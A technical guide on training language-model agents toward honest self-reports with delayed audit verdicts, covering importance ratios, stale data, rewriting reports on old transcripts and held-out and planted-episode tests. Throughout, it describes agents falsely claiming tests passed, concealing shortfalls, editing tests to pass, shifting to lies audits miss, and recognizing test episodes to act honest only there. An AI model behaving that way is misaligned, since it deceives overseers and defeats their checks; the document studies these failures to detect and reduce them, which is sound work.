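Bandit methods learn by trying the same few options repeatedly. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes language-model training as a bandit problem in which the options are complete responses and the policy changes at every iteration. An agent that writes reports of several hundred words will almost never write the same one twice. Learning from one report affects others only through the weights they share, and the bandit results above don't cover learning of that kind.

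One could instead treat each version of the agent as an option, but a developer who updates daily would have to freeze the agent to use one version for a long stretch. Pike-Burke and colleagues show that when the source of each verdict is unknown, the error from overlapping stretches is about the difference between successive options times $\mathbb{E}[\tau]/n$, the average delay divided by the length of the stretch. The average delay in the running example is 10.5 days, so after 21 days with one version the error would still be half the difference that the developer wants to measure. Storing an identifier with every episode removes this problem, so it is more useful than any method for working without identifiers.

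Regret also leaves out the main harm of delay in training, so the additive bound does not limit it. A bandit learner makes some poor choices while it waits for feedback, but its options don't get worse. An agent that trains on provisional rewards changes during the wait, so by the time the settlement arrives, the judge's errors have already influenced the policy.

Even the analysis by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues assumes that the opponent sets all losses before learning starts. But training can change which lies the agent tells, and therefore what share of them surface within 14 days. If the average delay of adverse verdicts rises during training, the developer should check whether the audit queue has grown. If it has not, the agent may be learning to write false reports that take longer to expose.

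## Apply a late verdict to a policy that has since changed

By the time an audit shows that a report was false, the agent has changed. In the running example, it has gone through an average of 20 updates. It may now make the same claim less often, more often or in different words. A developer can still train on the old report by weighting it to match the current agent's behaviour. If the audit established what happened in the episode, the developer can instead ask the current agent for a new report on it.

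### The importance ratio

The policy gradient is an average over reports from the current policy $\pi_\theta$, but the audited reports come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Multiplying and dividing by the old probability turns one average into the other:

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,(R-b)\,u(z) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{old}}(z)\,\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z)}}_{\lambda(z)}\,(R-b)\,u(z)$$

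Both probabilities are for report $z$ given the same task and work. The direction $u(z)$ makes the report more likely at the current weights, and the factor $\lambda$ is the importance ratio.

Suppose the old agent denied half of its shortfalls and the current one denies a fifth. A denial then has a ratio of 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5) and an admission has a ratio of 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5). Of 100 old reports on shortfalls, the 50 denials count as 20 and the 50 admissions count as 80, which matches the current agent's mix.

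Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds that the agent denies a shortfall, and the reward is −1 for a denial and 0 for an admission. If the baseline is the old agent's average reward, the update without the ratio changes the log-odds by −0.25 on average, whatever the current agent does. The correct change is −0.16 if the current agent denies a fifth of its shortfalls and about −0.01 if it denies one in a hundred. The uncorrected update therefore moves the log-odds in the right direction here, but it doesn't shrink as the agent lies less.

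The ratio has to multiply the whole advantage, including the baseline, because a constant reward affects a later policy even though it has no average effect on the one that wrote the outputs. A positive constant pulls the current policy back towards the old one, and a negative one pushes it further away. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) explain this in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

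Unequal weights also reduce precision. The effective sample size is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For the 100 reports above, the effective sample size is $100^2/(50 \times 0.4^2 + 50 \times 1.6^2) \approx 74$. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable Asynchrony* that a weighted update is about as noisy as an ordinary update from this smaller number of samples, as long as the weights are only weakly related to the individual updates.

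### Long texts lose almost all their precision

A model's probability for a report is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the ratio is a product too, and its logarithm is a sum. If the log ratios of $T$ tokens are independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has variance $v = T\sigma^2$. Treat the sum as normally distributed. The average of $\lambda$ under the old policy is always 1, which requires the sum to have mean $-v/2$. The average of $\lambda^2$ is then $e^{v}$, and the share of the effective sample size that remains is

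$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]} = e^{-T\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$, a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%.

| Tokens | Standard deviation of the log ratio | Share of effective sample size left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.71 | 61% |
| 300 | 0.87 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | 7.1 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ |

A 300-token report, the length in the running example, keeps about half of its value. An entire 20,000-token episode keeps practically none.

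The formula probably overestimates the effective sample size, because real ratios have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. When Li, Zhou and Lan trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on outputs from its starting weights, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, three steps earlier than the normal approximation predicted.

The spread $\sigma$ also grows with the delay, so the developer loses the most information from false reports, where it is needed most. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.05 after 10 updates, the average wait for a verdict on a true report. After 20 updates, the average wait for a false one, $\sigma^2$ has doubled if successive updates point in unrelated directions and quadrupled if they all point the same way. A 300-token report then keeps between 5% and 22% of its value, so the 25 audited lies that come back each day would provide about as much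 information as one to six fresh ones.

### Correct only the report's tokens

The ratio for a whole episode is the ratio for the work times the ratio for the report. (The tools' replies cancel, because they depend only on what the agent did.) The work's ratio ruins the estimate, so the developer should leave it out, hold the old transcript fixed and correct only the report:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid w)}\big[\lambda(z)\,(R-b)\,u(z)\big]$$

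This is the exact gradient for the slightly different goal of having the current agent report well on the old agent's work. Rewarding the work itself would still require the missing ratio.

The omission does not reward lying, because the highest-reward report on a given transcript doesn't depend on how often such work occurs. But it changes how much practice the agent gets in each situation. Suppose the old agent edited the tests to make them pass in 0.1% of episodes and the current one does so in 3%. At 500 audits a day, audits of the old agent include one such episode every two days on average, while audits of the current agent would include 15 a day. The agent therefore gets little training in admitting this newly common misconduct until audits of recent episodes return.

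Developers can also apply the correction to less text. If each report opens with a fixed line stating whether the work fell short, and the verdict concerns only that line, the ratio and the update can be computed from that line's tokens alone. A ten-token line at $\sigma = 0.05$ keeps 98% of the effective sample size. The rest of the report would get no reward of its own, though, and could contradict the first line.

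When an audit gives only a count for a batch of 20 reports, it is enough to weight each report by its own ratio. The other 19 rewards still cancel on average, because $\lambda_i u_i$ averages zero under the old policy. Multiplying all 20 ratios together would treat the batch as a single 6,000-token text and leave about three ten-millionths of the effective sample size.

### Less noisy ratios and their biases

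Most training code avoids the full product of token ratios. Each alternative reduces the noise but introduces a bias.

| Method | Weight | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-report ratio | Product of all token ratios | None |
| Per-token ratio | Each token's own ratio | Ignores how likely the current policy is to reach that token |
| Geometric mean | Product to the power $1/T$ | Corrects very little |
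| Truncation | Ratio, up to a cap | Too little weight on reports that have become much more common |
| Masking | Zero if the ratio is extreme | No weight at all on those reports |
| Clipping | Token ratio, but no update once the token has moved far enough | Loses part of the signal as the policies diverge |

Suppose a false report reads "All tests pass. I ran them twice." The current agent is a thousand times less likely to write the first sentence than the agent that wrote the report, but just as likely to follow it with the second. The whole-report ratio is 0.001, so the penalty almost vanishes. Per-token ratios are close to 1 throughout the second sentence, so those tokens get the full penalty. For a 300-token report with the same overall ratio, the geometric mean of the per-token ratios is $0.001^{1/300} \approx 0.98$, which is nearly the same as no correction.

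Truncation affects lies that have become more common. With a cap of 8, a lie that the agent now tells 30 times as often gets about a quarter of the penalty it should. Under the normal approximation, the cap removes less than 1% of the average weight of 300-token reports at $\sigma = 0.05$ and about 21% at $\sigma = 0.10$. The capped weights then average less than 1, so a baseline no longer cancels exactly. Some limit is still necessary in practice. *RAPID* (2025) found it crucial to clip the ratio of the whole output, because token ratios otherwise compounded. Among the truncation and masking methods that Huang and colleagues compared, a cap of 8 on the whole-output ratio delayed collapse the longest. (This cap is separate from one on the audit weight.)

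Clipping, the standard method in GRPO, limits updates in only one direction. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a penalized token stops receiving updates once its ratio falls below 0.8. If its ratio rises above 1.2, the penalty continues and grows with the ratio. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* concludes that clipping limits the statistical problems caused by large ratios rather than directly improving optimization.

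Li, Zhou and Lan compared several of these corrections on an arithmetic game. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on outputs that all came from its starting weights.

| Correction | Accuracy after 40 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Model before training | 8.2% |
| None | 0.2% |
| Clipping against the weights just before each update | 0.0% |
| Removing the pull towards or away from the old policy | 12.2% |
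| Truncated per-token ratio | 20.9% |
| Both of the last two | 32.0% |
| Fresh outputs, no correction needed | 46.5% |

Even the best correction in the table kept only about 60% of the gain from fresh outputs. The clipping result suggests that a developer can easily disable the correction by mistake, because training code often recomputes the "old" probabilities just before an update. For a report that is weeks old, every ratio then starts at 1, and the code doesn't correct for how the policy has changed since the report. The developer has to use the probabilities stored when the agent wrote the report.

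Stored probabilities also introduce an error, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Li, Zhou and Lan separate this error from the effect of training by also computing the old weights' probabilities in the training software. A developer can do this with little extra compute on the day of the report, while those weights are still loaded.

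### How much staleness training tolerates

Language-model training often uses outputs that are a few updates old, because it is faster to generate text and update the weights at the same time. Experiments on this practice show how well training works with older data.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides an output's age into the model updates that happen while the output is being written and those that happen while it waits to be used. Audit delay is of the second kind, and it adds the same age to every token. In tests on maths problems with lags of up to 8 updates, larger lags slowed early learning. In a separate comparison, training on unfiltered stale outputs reached 36.3% accuracy, against 41.1% for fresh ones. The gap was larger, 29.2% against 45.1%, on problems where the model also ran code over several turns, which is closer to an agent's work.

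They closed both gaps by discarding surplus outputs, preferably those that had waited longest or that the current model had become more or less likely to write. This works poorly for audits because verdicts on false reports arrive more slowly, so any age limit discards a larger share of them than of verdicts on true reports.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested training on much older outputs. They generated a large set of outputs and trained on it for 1,024 updates before generating the next, instead of the usual 4 or so. Standard GRPO lost between 4 and 9 percentage points of accuracy across five models. Their modified version matched or beat standard GRPO trained with the usual staleness on four of the five. The average output was only about 500 updates old, because each set started out fresh. When they used a single set for all 4,096 updates, accuracy on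 one model fell from 48.0% to 45.7%.

Whether a delay is safe depends on the size of the updates made during it as well as their number. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the outputs. Two small Llama models trained stably when the product of the two numbers was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training collapsed after 32 updates even with a refresh every 8 updates. Some runs improved before they collapsed, so rising rewards early on don't show that a delay is safe.

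These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tian and colleagues, who used the same learning rate with 1,024 updates between refreshes. Multiplying those two numbers gives about 320 times the product at which Song and colleagues saw collapse. Both studies included Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The training problems differed, and Tian and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, which could hide a later collapse, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap. A developer should therefore measure the tolerance of their own setup instead of relying on a figure from either study.

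All of these lags are short compared with audit delays. In the experiments by Li, Ling and colleagues, each update took between 26 and 97 seconds, so nonstop training at that speed would make between 12,000 and 46,000 updates in 14 days. The runs of 4,096 updates by Tian and colleagues took between 12 and 68 hours, so with a ten-day audit delay they would have ended more than a week before a typical verdict arrived. The running example makes only one update a day, but each update draws on 10,000 episodes and may change the agent more.

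### Late penalties and the cause of collapse

Tian and colleagues also studied how training on stale data fails. With the standard clipping limits, more and more tokens stopped receiving updates, and accuracy levelled off. When they relaxed the limits to 0 and 5, the model learned well at first and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average probability ratio of tokens in penalized answers dropped sharply, because training kept lowering the probability of answers that the model had almost stopped giving.

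To find the harmful tokens, they then marked the tokens in each penalized answer whose ratios had fallen below 0.0001. Ignoring only the marked tokens did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring the unmarked tokens after the first marked one did. Those later tokens have ordinary ratios, like the second sentence of the false test report, so per-token ratios did not block the penalty on them. They therefore dropped every penalized answer that contained a marked token. In the main experiments, this removed between 0.2% and 4% of all tokens on average, depending on the model.

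Penalties for false reports are updates of this kind. If training is working, the agent tells a given lie less often by the time the penalty for it arrives. A late penalty therefore tends to apply to a report that the current agent rarely writes, and to be 20 times as strong as usual.

The developer should therefore use the whole-report ratio for late penalties, which is possible because reports are short. If the lie has become a thousand times rarer, the penalty shrinks from −20 to −0.02. Dropping penalized reports that contain a token with a tiny ratio then has little effect, because most of them would have almost no weight anyway. If the agent now tells the lie three times as often, the penalty should grow to −60. A tight cap on the ratio would weaken the penalty for lies that training has made more common.

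Huang and colleagues also suggest multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the remaining share of the effective sample size as a further safeguard. With 47% remaining, each update would be about 69% of its normal size. Their full method, which also uses a baseline designed for weighted data, stayed stable with outputs up to 128 updates old.

### Write new reports on old transcripts

If the audit produced a finding, the developer can avoid the ratio altogether:

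1. Load the stored transcript, up to the point where the agent wrote its report.
2. Have the current model write several new reports, for example eight.
3. Compare each report with the finding and assign the target reward.
4. Update the model on the new reports' tokens only, leaving the transcript out of the update.

The current policy wrote these reports, so their ratio is 1. An automatic judge can do step 3, which is much easier than before because the judge is given the finding. If every episode had the same audit rate, the audited transcripts are a fair sample of the old work, so the rewards don't need the weight of 20 either.

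Each finding also provides more information this way. Suppose, as before, that 10% of episodes fall short and the agent conceals half of these shortfalls. A day's 500 audits then find 50 shortfalls, 25 of which the old agent concealed. If the current model also conceals half the time, eight new reports on each of the 50 shortfalls give about 200 lies to train on. Because these lies concern only 50 situations, they provide less information than 200 independent lies would.

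Training repeatedly on the same 25 old lies instead is likely to teach the model much less. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, computed an update from 16 answers to a maths problem and measured how well it matched the rewards of 48 other answers to the same problem. The match was about a ninth as strong as on the original 16, which suggests that reusing a sample mostly fits the model to the particular answers in it.

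New reports also reflect the agent's current behavior. If provisional rewards have made denials more common, more of the eight reports will be denials, and the update against them will be stronger. If the agent has stopped lying about this kind of work, all eight will be true, and with a group baseline there will be no update.

The extra computation is modest. At 20,000 tokens per transcript and 300 per report, a day's 500 findings require the model to read 10 million tokens and write 1.2 million, compared with about 200 million tokens in the day's episodes.

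Related methods already work for solving tasks. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) has the current model continue from the openings of stored solutions to hard problems but doesn't train on those openings. Training directly on the stored text, with or without importance ratios, could make learning less stable in that setting. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) replays coding agents' saved actions to restore the state of the code, then trains only on what the current model does next. Training on the old tokens too would assign them credit or blame for a result they didn't produce. Both papers have the model continue a task rather than report on it, so the case for using the method with self-reports rests on analogy and needs its own test.

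### Where new reports fall short

The method needs a finding about what the agent did, but some audits provide only a verdict. A customer may say that a report was wrong without explaining what happened. An auditor may also have checked only the claims in the old report. If a new report makes a different claim, for example about security, the finding can't show whether that claim is true. Auditors should therefore record what they learn about the agent's conduct in general, including in episodes where nothing went wrong.

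Clean episodes also matter because, without them, a model that always confessed would get the highest reward. Auditors tend to describe faults in detail and write "no problems" otherwise, so a developer who used only the detailed findings would be training only on transcripts that contain a shortfall.

A verdict on an audit batch usually can't grade new reports, because a finding such as "two of these 20 reports were false" applies only to the old ones. A count of shortfalls is more useful because it describes what the agent did. If $K$ of the batch's 20 episodes fell short and the general rate is 10%, the other 19 episodes contribute 1.9 shortfalls on average, so $K - 1.9$ is a correct estimate on average of whether any given episode fell short. The yes/no reward depends on the finding only through $s$ and is linear in $s$, so the developer can substitute this estimate for $s$. The estimate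 has a variance of about 1.7, which makes a single score nearly meaningless, so the method requires many batches.

Old transcripts also contain only old kinds of misconduct, whether or not the developer uses ratios. An agent that has learned a new way to cheat gets no practice in admitting it until the audit results for recent episodes arrive.

The least understood problem is that the updated model reports on what an earlier version of itself did. Twenty updates may change the model very little, and if the transcript includes the old agent's reasoning, the new model can find most of what it needs there. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) goes further and has a student model continue from the stored actions of a different teacher model, again on the task itself rather than on self-reports. But the observer's lead over outside models in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*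 suggests that a self-report may also draw on information that isn't in the transcript. New reports on old transcripts could therefore teach the agent to read logs carefully without teaching it to disclose what they leave out.

The agent might also learn to recognize replayed transcripts by their old dates, outdated tools or unfamiliar phrasing, and report honestly on those while lying about fresh work. Training on replays alone would not correct this, and only audits of fresh reports would reveal it.

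### Which method to use

| What the developer has | Use |
| --- | --- |
| A finding and the stored transcript | New reports by the current model |
| A verdict or batch count without a finding, with stored token probabilities and a known audit rate | The old report with its whole-report ratio, as long as at least half of the effective sample size remains |
| A reliable verdict, but the ratio is too noisy or the audit rate is unknown | Training data for the judge only |
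| A verdict that matches no particular report, or that a second audit overturned | Nothing |

Even an old verdict can improve the judge, because whether a report agrees with the record does not depend on which model wrote it. The judge's error rates may still differ on newer reports.

The threshold of one half comes from Li, Zhou and Lan, whose importance weighting failed at about that point. They measured it on per-token ratios, which vary far less than whole-report ratios, so here it is a cautious starting point, not a proven limit. For whole reports, the developer can also calculate the effective number of lies in the weighted data and collect more verdicts if it is too small.

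The developer should not apply the threshold separately to true and false reports, because that would keep most of the confirmations and discard the penalties. In the running example, a typical verdict on a true report arrives with nearly half of its value left, and one on a false report with at most a quarter. It is safer to set one age limit for all reports before any verdicts arrive, and to divide each verdict's weight by its chance of returning within that limit. Half of the effective sample size remains for about nine updates. By then, 59% of the verdicts on true reports have returned but only 36% of those on false reports, so the weight on an audited lie would rise from 20 to about 55, even before the importance ratio is applied. With delays this long, paying auditors to write down findings is likely to help more than refining the ratio.

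## Combine the corrections in one update and test whether reports become more honest

A developer who combines all these corrections must avoid counting any of them twice. One way is to give new reports the judge's score immediately and, in the same daily update, use the results of earlier audits to correct for the judge's errors.

### The procedure

```
EVERY DAY

Record and draw
  for each new episode i:
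    f[i] = judge's score for the report
    p[i] = audit rate, from a rule fixed in advance
    store transcript, report, token probabilities, f[i], p[i]
    draw episode i for audit with probability p[i]
    add to update:  report i,  f[i] - baseline

Correct individual reports
  for each audit result that came back within 14 days:
    if the audit failed: return it to the auditors and skip it
    weight = 1 / (p[i] * rho)
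    if the auditors recorded a finding:
      the current agent writes 8 new reports on transcript i
      for each new report z:
        add to update:  z,  weight/8 * (reward of z given the finding

- judge's score for z)
    otherwise:
      ratio = probability of report i now / when written
      add to update:  report i,  weight * ratio * (r[i] - f[i])

Correct audit batches
  for each batch total S that came back within 14 days:
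    c = S - sum of f[j] in the batch
    c = c - average c of earlier batches
    for each report j in the batch:
      add to update:  report j,  weight * ratio[j] * c

Update
  divide the total by a fixed constant
  change the model's weights, using only the reports' tokens
```

Here `rho` is the chance that a result of this kind comes back within 14 days, and `r[i]` is the verdict's reward after correcting for audit errors. Each episode belongs either to the work that auditors check individually or to the work they check in batches, because correcting it both ways would count the correction twice.

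Today's judge scores and today's audit results concern different episodes. They still add up, because the importance ratios and the new reports make the old audits represent what the current agent writes. With $u$ for the direction that makes a report more likely, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[f\,u] + \mathbb{E}[(r - f)\,u] = \mathbb{E}[r\,u]$$

The judge's score cancels, leaving the target reward for the current agent's reports, but only if both parts use the same judge. For 14 days after a change of judge, the update would add the new judge's errors and subtract the old judge's, so such changes should be rare.

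### Why the steps come in this order

Most of the steps multiply a reward by a number and can be done in any order, but order matters for the steps that subtract, add up or divide by something that depends on the rewards.

The developer has to subtract the judge's score before weighting. A lie that the judge already rejected needs no correction, because $-1 - (-1) = 0$. Weighting the verdict first would instead give a correction of about $-40 + 1 = -39$. In an audit batch, the developer has to include the judge's scores in the sum before applying any ratio, because the count describes the reports as the old agent wrote them.

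Dividing by a group's standard deviation after weighting does the most damage, because it cancels the weights. Dividing the whole update by one number is much safer. *ViRA* (2026), which analyses rewards for sets of outputs, proves that even if this number is estimated from the training batch, the update's direction approaches the correct one as the batch grows. Using a fixed constant avoids the small bias that remains.

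The first step is to record the token probabilities when the agent writes its report, because the importance ratio is calculated from them. The ratio also depends on which software generated the text. Some developers save money by generating text with a compressed copy of the model, whose probabilities can differ from the full model's. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) measured a copy with 4-bit weights and found that 18.6% of its token ratios fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio for a 300-token report is the product of 300 such ratios, so it would be nearly useless even before training changed the model.

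The check for failed audits prevents the update from treating a lie as a true report. An audit can fail for reasons unrelated to the report, such as a broken test server. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) separate such failures from valid negative verdicts in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, a review of how developers manage reinforcement learning runs. Here, a failed audit is more likely to be counted as a true report than as a negative verdict. Verma describes training software that silently scores a missing reward as 0, which is the reward for a true report in the running example. If the audit of a lie failed, and the judge had correctly rejected that lie, the lie would then get a correction of about +27.

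Training software may also split one episode into several rows of data. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that this gives the episode extra influence unless the code compensates. If a single report has a weight of 40, one extra row adds another 40.

### One day of the running example

Today's audit results come from reports made in the past 14 days. If the share of false reports has been steady, the day's figures are as follows.

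| | Reports | False reports among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written today | 10,000 | 500 |
| Drawn for audit | 500 | 25 |
| Usable verdicts that arrive today | 370 | 12.6 |
| Worth of those verdicts after importance ratios, in equally weighted reports | 225 | about 7 |

The last row is for a developer who has only verdicts and must reuse the old reports. The usable verdicts are about six days old on average. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, 300-token reports with this mix of ages keep about 61% of their effective sample size.

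The weights multiply. An audited lie gets 20 for sampling and about 2 for delay, for a combined weight of about 40, and a true report gets 20 times 1.3, or about 27. The importance ratio then multiplies these weights. If the current agent tells the lie three times as often as the old one did, the lie's weight is about 120, and if it tells the lie a tenth as often, the weight is about 4.

With the judge that is wrong on 2% of reports, today's judge scores add up to −400. The judge accepted about 3.8 of the 12.6 lies, and correcting those scores adds −150. It also rejected about 1.9 of the 358 true reports, and correcting those adds 50, which brings the sum to the correct total of −500. But fewer than six audit results a day change the total, and the correction for accepted lies depends on about four of them.

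If the auditors record findings, having the current agent write new reports on the audited episodes spreads the correction more widely. The day's results cover about 31 episodes with a shortfall. If the agent still conceals half of its shortfalls and the judge misses the usual share of lies, eight new reports on each episode would include about 38 lies that the judge accepts, instead of four.

### Capping the product of the weights

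A developer may want to cap a weight of 120. The table shows the effect of capping on lies that the judge accepts, for reports about a week old and normally distributed log ratios. The last column compares the noise in a day's total penalty with its average.

| Cap on the product | Average penalty for a lie | Variance of the penalty | Noise in the day's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 65 | 66% |
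| 80 | 0.92 | 44 | 59% |
| 40 | 0.73 | 24 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.46 | 9 | 52% |

A cap of 20 reduces the variance by a factor of seven, but mostly because it reduces the penalty by more than half. The noise falls only from 66% to 52% of the penalty. The remaining noise comes from the small number of lies that audits catch, which no cap can change.

A cap on the product, like a cap on the ratio alone, weakens the penalty most for lies that training has made more common.

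Some methods drop the importance ratio. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) does so when it trains a model on its own second attempts at a task, and treats the resulting mild bias as less harmful than the ratio's noise. Dropping the ratio is less safe for late penalties, because a lie that the agent has almost stopped telling would still get a weight of 40.

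The sampling and delay weights have known upper limits, so only the ratio needs a cap, and a cap of 8 is loose enough for reports this short. The developer can halve the noise by combining four days of results in one update.

### Test with audits that training never uses

A rising reward does not show that reports are becoming more honest. Verma describes a model that answered questions with a search tool. Its reward gave points for a correct answer and for using the retrieved text, and subtracted points for needless or badly formed searches. The model could earn points for good search habits even when its answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A reward for self-reports has the same flaw if it gives points for detail or a candid tone even when the report is false.

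The size of that fall is uncertain, because two evaluations of one model can differ by as much. Verma also evaluated a later version of the model twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got 30.8% and 23.1%. The book leaves the difference unresolved. A developer should therefore settle on one evaluation procedure before comparing two versions of an agent.

For self-reports, the held-out set is a random sample of episodes that auditors check completely. The developer draws it after the agent has reported and removes those episodes from the update. The developer must not use the results of these audits to fit the judge or to estimate how long verdicts take.

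The random audits used in training also estimate the share of false reports, but training discourages only the lies that those audits catch, so a second, held-out set is needed. Li and colleagues warn that a strong checker with blind spots would push a model towards them. Suppose the agent in the running example still writes 500 false reports a day, but switches entirely to subtle lies that audits miss 60% of the time. The training audits would then find 10 lies a day instead of 20, and lying would appear to have halved. The held-out audits should therefore be more thorough than the training audits, and different people should carry them out.

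Testing the agent's work cannot replace auditing its reports. In the programming experiment by Li and colleagues, models trained with random audits cheated on 49% to 62% of new problems and models trained with targeted audits on at most 0.3%, with no detectable difference in accuracy on those problems. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a similar result. Training that penalized long answers left accuracy largely intact, but the model less often disclosed the hints that had influenced its answers.

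### How many audits the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the share of false reports has fallen from $q_1$ to $q_2$. The number of audited reports needed in each period is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)\big]}{(q_1 - q_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

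| False reports before | False reports after | Audits in each period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes 900 audits before and 900 after, or nearly four days of the running example's audit budget. The developer should take each set from a single day, because the agent changes with every update. Nearly all the verdicts arrive within about 60 days, and the developer should wait until then to compare the sets.

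These figures assume perfect audits. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%, the share of adverse verdicts falls only from 5.9% to 3.95%. The developer then needs about 1,900 audits in each period, about twice as many as with perfect audits.

Frequent testing makes false positives more likely. A developer who ran a separate test at the 5% significance level every month for a year would have a 46% chance of finding at least one change even if honesty stayed the same ($1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$). It is better to decide in advance when to test and which comparison counts.

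A fall also does not prove that the audits caused it, because the agent's tasks or abilities may have changed too. To compare this procedure with another, the developer needs several training runs of each. Verma found that the results of identical runs had a standard deviation of about five percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point difference in accuracy takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a two-point difference takes 99. The spread for false reports may be smaller, but measuring it takes more than one run.

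### Planted episodes

A developer can get faster results by building episodes whose facts are known in advance. For example, the agent could be given a test tool that prints "passed" without running any tests, and whose log shows that none ran. If the agent then reports that the tests passed, the developer knows the claim is false without an audit. The agent must be able to notice the fault but not repair it. If it could repair the fault, the developer would have to check whether it had.

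Testing with planted episodes takes a much smaller sample because every planted episode can contain a shortfall. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% in the share of shortfalls that the agent conceals takes about 55 shortfalls in each period. That means about 55 planted episodes, or about 550 ordinary ones if a tenth of them fall short.

Each episode with a planted fault also needs a matching clean episode that is identical except for the fault. Suppose training raises the rate at which an agent admits a fault from 50% to 90% in the faulty episodes, and from 2% to 60% in the clean ones. The agent now conceals far less, but its admissions have become almost worthless. If 10% of ordinary episodes contain a fault, the share of admissions that are correct falls from 74% to 14%.

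The same method can test the auditors. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes researchers who built a model with a hidden objective to see whether auditors could find it. A developer could write 100 false reports and mix them into the audit queue. If auditors missed 20 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. This test is much faster than rechecking favourable verdicts on ordinary reports.

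Planted episodes cannot show how often the agent lies in ordinary work, because they contain only faults the developer thought of and the agent may recognize them as tests. The developer should keep them out of training and replace them regularly. If concealment falls in planted episodes but not in held-out audits, the agent has probably learned to recognize the tests or the type of fault.

### Faults and their signs

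| Fault | Sign | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent learns to satisfy the judge | Judge scores rise, but held-out audits find as many false reports as before | Refit the judge on training audits |
| Admissions become routine | Admissions rise in clean planted episodes as well as faulty ones | Raise the penalty for false admissions and audit more of them |
| False reports gather in rarely audited tasks | In the held-out set, false reports are more common where the audit rate is low | Raise the lowest audit rate |
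| A few episodes dominate the updates | An update contains fewer than about ten effective lies | Combine several days, or have the agent write new reports on old transcripts |
| The agent switches to lies that audits miss | Held-out audits find more lies than training audits of the same reports | Make the training audits more thorough |
| Failed audits count as favourable | The code has more audit rewards than auditors have completed audits | Stop training and repair the records |
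| Groups give no signal | Every report in most groups earns the same reward | Use larger groups or a baseline from outside the group |

At the limit of ten effective lies, the noise in the total penalty is about 32%. A single day of the running example has fewer than ten, so its developer should combine results from the start.

A held-out set of 900 reports may be too small to show which tasks have more false reports. Tasks that make up a tenth of the work contribute only 90 reports. If 10% of those were false instead of 5%, the auditors would find about nine false reports instead of four or five, a difference that could easily be chance. The developer can sample rarely audited tasks more heavily and use the known sampling rates to reweight the results.

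Training can still work when many groups provide no signal. Verma describes a mathematics run in which 70% of the steps had zero loss, but the model kept learning from the rest. Zero loss is more worrying if held-out results have also stopped improving.

If judge scores rise and honesty does not, either the judge has become easier to fool or the audit corrections are too noisy to counteract its errors. The developer can tell which by tracking the daily sum of the corrections. In the running example, the sum averages −100 and varies by about 100 from day to day, so a month of results gives the average to within about 20. If the monthly average falls from −100 to −200 while the agent writes false reports no more often than before, that is a sign that the judge is accepting more of them. The developer should act on this quickly because, as Moya and colleagues show, accepted errors contribute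 to the update in proportion to how common they are, so training can push the agent harder towards them as they spread.
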